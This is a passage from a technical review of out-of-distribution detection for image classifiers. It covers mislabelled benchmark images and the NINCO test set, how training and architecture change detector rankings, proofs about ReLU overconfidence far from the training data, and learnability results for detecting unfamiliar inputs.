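The reverse problem is an "OOD" image that contains a known class. This is common with ImageNet, because its thousand classes cover much of what people photograph. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the popular OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K in *In or Out?* (2023). Excluding unclear cases, they found known classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species (photographs of plants, animals and fungi), 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures. The rates were much lower for OpenImage-O (4.9%) and the iNaturalist plants (2.5%).

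Some of these errors come from overlapping class names. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has a class "hay". Others are accidental, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky or a zebra among the striped textures.

Such images penalise better classifiers. In one photograph of a flying fox with oranges behind it, a vision transformer (a newer type of network) recognised the oranges, which are a known class, so MSP accepted the image, which the test counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the same image "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so MSP flagged it, which the test counted as a success.

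This could affect results on OpenOOD, which uses SSB-hard. If a detector ranked every truly OOD image below every ID image and treated the mislabelled 41.6% like any other ID images, it would get every comparison with truly OOD images right and half of those with mislabelled images. Its AUROC would be 58.4% + 20.8%, or about 79%. A detector could exceed that figure only by failing to recognise some of the known objects.

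Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect of mislabelled images by removing them from their samples. For a vision transformer on Species, the share of OOD images accepted at the 95% threshold fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis detector. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. The mislabelled images had therefore made both detectors look worse than they were and made the Mahalanobis detector's lead look smaller.

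They then built a clean test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves, with the classifier's five best guesses on screen to remind them of the thousand known classes, and left out any doubtful case. OpenOOD v1.5 includes NINCO in its near group. *ImageNet-OOD*, another hand-checked set, has 31,807 images in 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

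Rankings changed on NINCO's clean images. For a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the activations are, performed best on the older sets. The Mahalanobis detector performed best on NINCO, where a variant of it rose from sixth place to second. Among classifiers scored with MSP, transformers pretrained on CLIP's image-caption task led on the older sets, but ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, overtook them on NINCO.

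The choice of classifier changed the order even more. The table gives the share of OOD images accepted at the 95% threshold, averaged over NINCO's 64 classes.

| Score | Vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | ResNet-50, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.9% | 72.4% |
| Maximum logit | 37.8% | 74.3% |
| Energy score | 36.9% | 77.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 85.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 62.7% | 77.9% |

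The Mahalanobis detector is the best of these five on the transformer and the worst on the ResNet-50, where MSP comes first. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the benefit of pretraining on ImageNet-21K did not differ substantially between the NINCO classes it contains and the rest, which suggests that the overlap does not give pretrained models a large unfair advantage.

Even the best combination, the transformer with the Mahalanobis detector, failed on some classes. It accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, mostly as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. Its average acceptance rate of 27.5% is a poor guide to its performance on classes like these.

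The researchers also tried simple artificial images, such as plain black or white ones, which a camera might produce when it fails or something covers the lens. On a ConvNeXt, with or without pretraining, the Mahalanobis detector and ViM accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP flagged them all. Mahalanobis, ViM and a third detector based on activations failed several such tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. Choosing a detector by its average score on photographs can therefore miss these failures.

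### How training and architecture change the ranking

Most detectors are known for their results on one or two standard networks. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested how changing only the training affects detection. They collected 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, and ran 21 detectors on each. The eight OOD sets included the five from OpenOOD's ImageNet tests, MNIST, pictures of clothing, and the artificial images from Bitterwolf and colleagues.

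More accurate classifiers were better at OOD detection only up to the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, 76.2%, although many researchers had assumed that the relationship held generally. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it, so further gains in accuracy brought no improvement in detection and perhaps a slight decline. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images, which narrows the range of the largest logits and makes those of ID and OOD images overlap more.

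They also found that the kind of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of training recipe and detector explained another 21%, far more than the recipe or the detector did alone. ReAct, ASH and several other methods performed at or near their best on the standard ResNet-50, which their inventors had probably used to develop them.

SCALE, a relative of ASH, had the best average rank, at 5.2 out of 21. GRAM, which uses correlations between activations throughout the network, was close behind at 6.5. GRAM's high rank is surprising because it was among the weakest methods in OpenOOD v1.5, with AUROCs of 61.7% and 79.7% on the near and far groups for ImageNet-1K. The different test sets probably explain much of the discrepancy. Three of the eight sets in the newer study contain digits, clothing or artificial images, and OpenOOD's ImageNet tests have nothing like them. Krumpl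 and colleagues recommend GRAM for classifiers with unusual training, but an operator worried about new classes that resemble the known ones should look at the near-OOD results first.

MSP's results depended heavily on whether the classifier had labelled the ID images correctly. Its average AUROC was 90.7% against correctly classified ID images and 67.7% against misclassified ones. For the nearest-neighbour score, the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%. So MSP is slightly better at separating OOD images from correctly classified ID images, but it falls behind overall because it also gives low scores to misclassified ID images. An operator may want to flag those images anyway, as discussed in the section on MSP.

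Changing the architecture also changes how the methods rank. Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers that were more accurate on ImageNet than the ResNet-50 (about 81% compared with 76%), but found no clear advantage in OOD detection. ASH and ReAct, which did best on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers. How a network was trained may matter more than its architecture. Features from DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, gave better results in every comparison than those from an ordinary ImageNet classifier using a transformer of the same size. CLIP, used without further training, did better on far-OOD images but showed no consistent advantage on near-OOD ones.

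In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) compared convolutional networks trained from scratch with a fine-tuned vision transformer. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as ID datasets and measured areas under risk-coverage curves, which count wrong answers as well as accepted OOD images. On both kinds of network, scores based on class probabilities, including MSP, detected misclassified images best. When the OOD images differed strongly from the ID ones, methods that use distances and angles between activations did best on the convolutional networks. On the transformer, GradNorm was consistently among the strongest methods, although in OpenOOD it had scored near chance on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 (54.9% near, 57.6% far).

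The two researchers grouped the OOD sets by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space, instead of fixing the near and far groups by hand. SVHN's house numbers were at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 but far from Tiny ImageNet. The test sets still include the resized version of LSUN, six years after Tack and colleagues reported its artefacts, so the results for the groups that contain it need some caution.

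*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compares ResNet-18 networks trained with four objectives, each run five times under OpenOOD's rules. One objective was cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which rewards a high probability for the correct class. The others pull images of the same class together or train the network to rank them above the rest. Cross-entropy, scored by the largest softmax probability or by the entropy of the probabilities, gave the most consistent AUROC across near-OOD and far-OOD images. Each objective had its own kind of score, so the comparison is between pairs of objective and score.

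## Proofs about confidence far from the training data

A benchmark tests a detector only on the OOD images that someone has collected. Some researchers have instead proved statements about every input of a certain kind, under assumptions about the network or the data. The best-known proof is about networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

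### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

For any given input, each unit in such a network is either on, passing its value along unchanged, or off. As long as no unit switches, every layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula (strictly, an affine one, because of the constants) for the list of logits:

$$z(x) = Vx + a.$$

The matrix $V$ and the constants $a$ change only when a unit switches on or off. For example, a network with one input and the single unit $\max(0, x-2)$ has two regions, one below 2 and one above. With $N$ hidden units there are at most $2^N$ combinations of on and off, so the number of regions is finite. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. Convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling preserve this structure.

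Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what happens when someone multiplies an input $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$. For almost every $x$, there is a class $k$ for which

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \frac{e^{z_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(\alpha x)}} = 1.$$

The theorem assumes that no region has a matrix $V$ with two identical rows, because identical rows would make two logits change with the input in the same way. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network will hardly ever violate this assumption.

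In the proof, scaling up $x$ moves it away from the origin along a straight line. The line cannot return to a region it has left, because each region is convex and would have to contain the stretch in between. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. The class with the largest slope $v_k\cdot x$ leads every other class $j$ by

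$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + a_k - a_j,$$

which grows without limit, so the softmax probability of class $k$ tends to one. The word "almost" covers the rare directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope.

### What temperature and perturbation do to a distant input

In a simple two-class case, let the logit gap be 0.3 times the distance from the origin:

| Distance | Logit gap | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=1000$ |
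|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.500075 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.50075 |
| 50 | 15 | 0.9999997 | 0.50375 |

The high temperature lowers every confidence value, but the most distant point still ranks as the most familiar, because temperature alone cannot reorder inputs when there are only two classes. Adding classes does not remove the problem, because dividing the logits by 1,000 is the same as dividing the last layer's weights and constants by 1,000. The result is still a ReLU network, so the theorem applies to it too. In the example, confidence at $T=1000$ returns to 0.9999997 by a distance of 50,000.

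Hein and colleagues note that ODIN cannot detect such inputs either, particularly because its first step changes the image to increase the network's confidence. The earlier approximation of ODIN's score, the top logit minus the mean logit plus a gradient term, leads to the same conclusion. The gradient is the same everywhere in the last region, so the gradient term stays constant while the difference between the top and mean logits keeps growing.

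They also conclude that no technique based on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. This is too strong, because it holds only for detectors that treat a higher score as a sign of a more familiar input. An operator could also flag logit gaps far larger than any in the ID data, much as a typicality test flags densities that are too high. In the example, the gap at a distance of 50,000 is 15,000, which would be easy to notice.

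### Where the theorem applies

Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far an image can be scaled up. If the brightest pixel has a value of 0.8 in a range from 0 to 1, multiplying the image by more than 1.25 takes it outside that range. The theorem therefore does not directly cover images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers measured the smallest factor by which random noise images had to be scaled to give 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled images had values outside the valid range, so the researchers moved those values to the nearest limit. At a factor of 8.1, this sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, leaving a mostly white picture with darker specks. On all four networks, at least 98.7% of the corrected images still had a confidence above 95%. This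 experiment shows that high confidence on meaningless images is also a problem within the valid range, which does not follow from the theorem.

Other kinds of data do contain quantities that keep growing, such as time. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) predict the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan, the time of the scan and the patient's earlier records. They proved that ordinary ReLU classifiers become overconfident in such long-term predictions. Their training data came from 2005 to 2008, and the long-term tests used scans of earlier participants taken from 2016 onwards. They replaced the fixed weights of the last layer with a probability distribution over weights and averaged the resulting predictions, which substantially improved long-term performance, though the long-term test sets had only 103 observations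 in all.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) caution in *Exactness at Inference* that results for ReLU networks do not automatically extend to networks with smooth activation functions such as GELU, although a GELU network they measured also diverged on both sides of its training data.

Layer normalization makes a larger difference because it rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread for each input, so they cannot keep growing. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that the logits then stay bounded and confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to one. Batch normalization does not bound the logits, because it uses statistics from the training data, which a distant input can exceed by any amount.

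Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, a single layer normalization puts a limit on the expected output that holds for every input, however distant. Without layer normalization, some training sets lead to outputs that grow indefinitely. The limit depends on how the network reached its weights, because some weights that fit the training data equally well give arbitrarily large outputs, even with layer normalization.

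Layer normalization bounds the network's output, so the theorem's argument no longer applies, but it does not make the classifier uncertain about distant inputs. For example, if the logit gap levels off at 15, the confidence stays at 0.9999997 at every distance beyond that point.

### Radial basis functions and training on noise

Some classifiers do become uncertain far from their training data. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances between the input and the training examples $x_l$:

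$$z_k(x) = \sum_l w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}.$$

Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero. All the logits are then nearly equal, and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. If $r$ is the distance to the nearest training example and $A$ is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes, every probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ once

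$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}.$$

With ten classes, $\gamma=1$ and $A=100$, an input at least 2.64 away from every example gets probabilities between 0.09 and 0.11.

The guarantee is of limited use for raw images, because ordinary new pictures can also be far from every training picture. Hein and colleagues called obtaining a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem.

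For images they proposed changing the training instead. Half of each training batch consists of ordinary labelled pictures and the other half of noise, and the network minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(x_i,y_i) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{Z}\Big[\max_k \log p_k(Z)\Big].$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is the log of the largest class probability, averaged over noise images $Z$, which is lowest when all classes are equally probable. This is similar to outlier exposure, with noise in place of real images. To make the noise less artificial, Hein and colleagues scrambled the pixels of training images or drew random values, then blurred the result and restored its contrast.

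A stricter version trains on deliberately optimised noise. An algorithm searches near each noise image for one on which the network is more confident, and training then lowers the confidence on that image. The table shows AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| OOD images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
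| Optimised noise | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| LSUN classrooms | 87.2% | 86.4% | 85.8% |

Training on plain noise solved the problem only for plain noise. The network's average confidence on optimised noise was still 98.5%, compared with 11.2% after the stricter training. Neither kind of training increased the classification error, which was 8.9% with ordinary training and 8.4% with the stricter training.

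Detection improved greatly on SVHN, perhaps because blurred noise is smooth, like the house-number pictures in that dataset. It did not improve on CIFAR-100 or classroom images. Training on noise is therefore little help to an operator who expects new classes that look like the old ones.

The theorem still holds. The CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence when the researchers scaled up noise images, but the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3. For CIFAR-100, the factor stayed at 9.9. After the researchers moved the pixel values back into range, 3.4% of CIFAR-10 noise images had a confidence above 95%, down from 99.9%.

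### Ensembles and other measures of uncertainty

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) studied whether comparing several networks can help detect inputs with one extreme feature, such as a laboratory value far beyond the range in a patient dataset. They proved that four measures of uncertainty approach fixed values as the feature grows: the largest softmax probability, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and the mutual information, which isolates the disagreement between networks. The result covers ensembles of separately trained ReLU networks and repeated runs of one network with different units randomly switched off.

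This is because each network eventually enters its own last region, where it usually assigns one class a probability near 1. If three of five networks predict "healthy" and two predict "ill", the averaged probabilities are about 0.6 and 0.4, whether the laboratory value is 100 or 1,000 times the normal level.

Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot reliably detect OOD inputs. Their theorem is weaker than that conclusion, because the fixed value that an uncertainty measure approaches need not be low. The five networks in the example disagree strongly, so an operator could flag the patient. But if all five converge on the same class, every measure indicates near certainty, and moving the input further from the data never corrects this.

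Their experiments are consistent with this interpretation. On two interlocking crescents of points, a standard test for classifiers, a single network and an ordinary ensemble both had large open areas of constant certainty. These areas were much smaller for an ensemble trained to encourage differences among its members. The theorem also requires every logit to depend on the growing feature in the last region, a condition that can fail when a decision boundary runs parallel to that feature's axis. The theorem does not cover categorical features, such as blood type, because they cannot be scaled up.

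### An extra class that wins at a distance

Rashid and colleagues obtained a guarantee for neural networks by adding a class for OOD inputs. Its logit uses the squares of the last-layer activations $h$, where an ordinary logit uses the activations themselves:

$$z_{K+1} = \sum_i w_i h_i^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0.$$

The square of a growing number eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of that number. Suppose that, for a single activation $h$, a known class has the logit $2h$ and an extra class has the logit $0.1h^2 - 5$. At $h=5$ the known class has the larger logit, 10 against −2.5, but at $h=50$ the extra class does, 245 against 100. Rashid and colleagues proved that with such an extra class, the probability of a known class can never tend to one as an input moves away from the training data, and that in a ReLU network the extra class eventually has the largest logit in almost every direction.

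The proof covers only distant inputs, so the extra class was trained on 300,000 assorted images to detect nearer inputs. The table gives FPR95, the share of OOD inputs accepted, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The distant inputs in the table are noise images multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | Distant noise | Average of six ordinary OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 100.0% | 51.1% |
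| Outlier exposure | 100.0% | 11.7% |
| Density model of the activations | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| Extra class, ordinary logit | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Extra class, squared activations | 0.0% | 6.0% |

The squared activations make detection reliable on distant noise. With an ordinary logit, the average of 20% and its margin of error match what one complete failure in five training runs would produce. On the six ordinary sets, the two extra-class methods perform about equally, so their gain over MSP there must come mainly from training on OOD images. Two of those six sets also consist of noise, which makes the averages look better than they would on new classes alone.

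### What a detector can learn from in-distribution data alone

The results so far concern particular kinds of network. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked a broader question: can any algorithm that trains only on ID data come with a guarantee? They use the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A problem is learnable if there is an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ that, after training on a sample $S$ of $n$ ID examples, satisfies

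$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(\mathcal{A}(S)) - \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0.$$

Here $R_D$ is the expected loss on a mixture $D$ of ID and OOD inputs, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of rules the algorithm can choose from. The formula requires the algorithm to come as close as desired to the best rule in $\mathcal{H}$, given enough data. The same $\epsilon(n)$ must hold for every mixture under consideration.

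This can be impossible when the ID and OOD distributions overlap. Suppose the inputs are single measurements, with ID values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and OOD values spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the best decision depends on how common OOD inputs are. If they make up 10% of all inputs, accepting this range gives an error rate of 5%, and rejecting it gives 45%. If they make up 90%, the two figures swap. The training data look the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot learn which decision is right, however much data it has.

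AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the ranking that maximizes it still depends on where they lie. With the same ID values, the OOD inputs might all lie between 0.2 and 0.3, or all between 0.7 and 0.8. Ranking the OOD range lowest gives an AUROC of 95% in either case, but no single ranking reaches 95% in both.

Fang and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial cases, no algorithm can meet this requirement for all possible mixtures. Even if ID and OOD inputs cannot overlap, learning is still impossible for many sets of rules with a finite VC dimension when the OOD inputs can lie anywhere outside the ID region. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way, and a finite value guarantees learning in ordinary classification.

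They also found that learning is possible when ID and OOD inputs are separated by a minimum distance, which is how they define far-OOD detection, provided the input space is bounded and the set of rules is suitable. They leave open whether near-OOD detection, where the two may overlap, is feasible. If the number of possible inputs is finite and ID and OOD inputs do not overlap, large enough networks with MSP, temperature-scaled or energy scores can also succeed. Digital images meet the finiteness condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per value, so this offers little practical reassurance.

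Fang and colleagues present the positive results as theoretical support for MSP, ODIN and the energy score. The support is limited because their algorithm can use any weights the network allows. Ordinary training optimizes only for correct classification of ID data, so it may not find weights that make these scores work.

It is just as easy to read too much into the negative results. They rule out a guarantee that covers every mixture, so Fang and colleagues advise against expecting a universal detector. They do not show that a particular detector will fail on a particular pair of datasets, and they do not apply when the operator can train on representative OOD examples.

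### A weaker demand makes more cases learnable

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of uniform learning, which fixes the number of training examples in advance for a desired accuracy and reliability. Under non-uniform learning, the number can depend on the data, as long as the algorithm eventually stops.

In far-OOD detection, every OOD input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from the ID region. A detector that accepts everything within $\tau$ of a training example and flags the rest therefore never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer with more examples. With $\tau=1$ and ID readings spread evenly over a range of length 10, about 30 examples cover more than 99% of the range on average. A range of length 10,000 takes about 30,000 examples for the same coverage. No fixed number of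 examples suffices for every possible range, so uniform learning fails, but the algorithm can check its false-alarm rate on fresh ID data and stop adding examples when the rate is low enough.

| Assumption about the data | Number of examples may depend on the data | Number of examples fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD regions do not overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| The regions are a known distance apart | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a known maximum size |
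| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density changes gradually | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, convex ID region, and ID data have a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions |

"Impossible" here means that no algorithm works for every case that satisfies the assumption. Some near-OOD detection is possible under the assumption in the third row. If the ID density can change only gradually, it has to fall towards zero before it reaches any OOD input, so a detector can safely accept regions where the density is clearly positive. This proof justifies Bishop's density threshold, but it requires an accurate density estimate and a known limit on how fast the density changes. Accurate estimates are hard to get for images,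 as shown by the models that assigned higher density to house numbers than to their own training data.

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever a perfect rule exists. Garov and Chaudhuri used rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. These rules have a VC dimension of 1, but a finite sample of ID numbers doesn't identify the missing number. A detector that accepts unseen numbers may accept the OOD one, and a detector that rejects them will flag many new ID inputs.

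Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, connect the problem to the older one of learning a category from positive examples alone. If the detector may use any rule, it can learn from a number of examples fixed in advance exactly when the set of all finite intersections of the original rules has a finite VC dimension. If it has to choose one of the original rules, those rules must have a finite VC dimension and also satisfy a condition that limits false acceptances outside the region the examples determine.

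A straight boundary in the plane is impossible to learn from ID examples alone under the first of these criteria, although it is among the easiest to learn from both ID and OOD examples. When the ID examples lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any unseen point of the circle from all of them, so the examples, however many there are, are not enough to determine whether that point is ID.

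## Whether class uncertainty can reveal an unfamiliar input

A classifier trained only on cars and trucks doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a dog from both. Li and colleagues used this example in 2025 to argue that softmax scores are unreliable for detecting new classes. The scores measure how certain the network is about which known class fits best. They don't measure whether any of those classes fits, and ordinary training never rewards the network for judging that correctly.

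LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, was trained on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then tested on the dataset's dogs. It labelled clear photographs of dogs as trucks with very high confidence, and the confidence values for dogs overlapped entirely with those for real trucks. If a dog triggers the truck features strongly enough to make the truck logit 6 higher than the car logit, the network's confidence is 99.8%, whatever else is in the picture.

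Comparing activations did not help either. Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. The activations for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fur, which dogs also have, is probably enough to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck.

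Networks with two or three classes are an extreme case. A network with a thousand classes has to learn many more features, so the ImageNet tests are better evidence about classifiers people actually use.

### Ambiguous photographs and confident mistakes

Many ImageNet photographs show several of the known classes at once. A picture of a desk may contain a keyboard, a screen and a mouse, and a classifier that divides its probability evenly among them has a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.33. These photographs come from the same source as the training data, so by the usual definition a detector should accept them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, the hand-checked set of new classes. The scores they tested separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

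The effect on the AUROC of a whole test set depends on how common such images are, because AUROC is an average over in-distribution (ID) images. If they made up 20% of the ID test images and the rest reached an AUROC of 80%, the overall AUROC would be 76%.

Striped textures cause the opposite error. None of the known classes is "striped", but the networks were as confident about these pictures as about ordinary ones, and every logit-based score did about as well as guessing. This example is weaker than it looks, because some of the confident answers may have been right. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known classes in about a quarter of the images they checked from this collection.

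With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images across 14 networks and three OOD sets. The averages for the maximum logit, the energy score and the entropy of the probabilities were also above 60%. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 77.4% of images with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest network, a ViT-G/14 vision transformer trained with DINOv2 on internet-scale data.

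Guessing would accept 95% of unfamiliar inputs, so the scores do help identify them. Pearce and colleagues' explanation, that unfamiliar pictures usually trigger the learned features only weakly, is compatible with all of these results. Li and colleagues show that this isn't guaranteed and often doesn't happen. Whether the whole approach is "fundamentally flawed", as they also claim, depends on what an operator needs. A score that measures class uncertainty rather than unfamiliarity can still be useful if it catches a third of inputs from new classes with almost no extra work, but not if safety depends on catching nearly all of them.

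### What an oracle finds in the activations

A detector can fail because the network never learned the relevant information, or because the detector does not extract it. To separate the two, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the last-layer activations of ID and OOD images. They gave it labels marking each image as ID or OOD, which no real detector has, and then tested it on new images from the same two sources.

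On difficult sets such as ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle made many mistakes. Li and colleagues call the shortfall, one minus the oracle's AUROC, an irreducible error due to indistinguishable features. For the largest network it was still over 5%. (This means an AUROC below 95%, not that the oracle mislabelled 5% of the images.)

"Irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate more of the images. The oracle also uses only the last layer, whereas ODIN's input perturbation depends on how every layer responds to the pixels. The test does show that much of the information is missing from the last layer, which most detectors rely on.

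The rest of the gap comes from activations irrelevant to the task. The Mahalanobis detector uses every direction in the activations. Li and colleagues instead kept only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD data, whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap between the Mahalanobis detector and the oracle.

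But choosing the directions required OOD images, and the choice did not transfer to other OOD datasets. An operator therefore can't tell which directions to keep without knowing what inputs will arrive. On a small vision transformer, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on the iNaturalist plants.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap with a different kind of detector, which measures how a transformer's output changes when parts of its attention mechanism are switched off. In 19 settings covering seven datasets, a linear reader trained on these measurements with OOD labels reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and detectors without such labels did not match it. The gap varied a lot. For memos in a collection of scanned documents, the labelled reader reached 98.5% and the ordinary Mahalanobis detector 93.7%. For a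 newsgroup about Mac hardware, the reader reached 88.2% and the detectors between 51% and 60%.

Balachandran also found that a mistake in building a test can look like a failure of detection. In the first version of the document test, the memos labelled "OOD" belonged to a class the network had been trained on, and the detector's AUROC was 32.6%. After the network was retrained without memos, the AUROC was 91.1%. An AUROC far below 50% can therefore be a reason to check the test before concluding that the detector failed.

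### Larger networks and broader training

Li and colleagues agree that training a network on broader data helps, since the network will then have learned what a dog looks like. Among 54 networks, those that classified ImageNet more accurately generally had a higher AUROC with MSP, although the correlation weakened above about 75% accuracy. On ImageNet-OOD, however, the oracle's shortfall shrank very slowly with size, and the best practical detector always performed worse than the oracle.

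Some of the improvement may come from networks having seen the test classes during pretraining. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better than others of similar accuracy on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21K. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues had found no substantial effect from seeing the test classes in pretraining. Both results may be right, since broad pretraining could help with all new classes and help more with the ones it includes.

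Another reply is that MSP remains hard to outperform, as it was on OpenOOD's near-OOD images. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and chose MSP as an example for that reason. It supports their case as much as it weakens it, because if activations for new and known classes overlap, every score computed from them works less well, and a more elaborate score adds little. They also tried adding MSP to the Mahalanobis score after putting both on the same scale. The sum did better than either alone for some networks on textures, but it had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist.

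### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure changes the training so that the network does get some practice with unfamiliar inputs. Alongside the labelled ID images, it uses a collection of outliers and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathrm{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathrm{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big].$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, is smallest when the network assigns equal probability to all $K$ classes on an outlier.

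Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 in this way, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and outliers from 597 classes in the style of Tiny ImageNet. Detection improved on most of the sets with new classes, but not on MNIST digits, which look nothing like the outliers.

The method reduced classification accuracy on ordinary test images, and by over 10% on images of the known classes that came from other sources or had added corruption. Two of the three shifted test sets, STL-10 and CINIC-10, contain photographs from ImageNet, as the outliers probably do. The network may have learned to associate the look of those photographs with outliers, in which case a different choice of outliers would reduce accuracy less. That would not explain losses on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. An operator whose cameras or lighting will change should measure the loss of accuracy before adopting the method.

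Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion from an engineering perspective. Detectors trained with OOD labels tend to do better than those trained without them, but they need complete and relevant examples. Nobody can collect such a set for a self-driving car, which may encounter something different every time.

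### Why a density model or an ensemble does not settle it

Li and colleagues reject the density $p(x)$, as well as class probabilities, as a measure of whether an input is OOD. Their reasons go beyond the high likelihoods that generative models gave to house numbers. The probability that an input is OOD, like the density ratio discussed earlier, also depends on $p(x \mid \mathrm{OOD})$.

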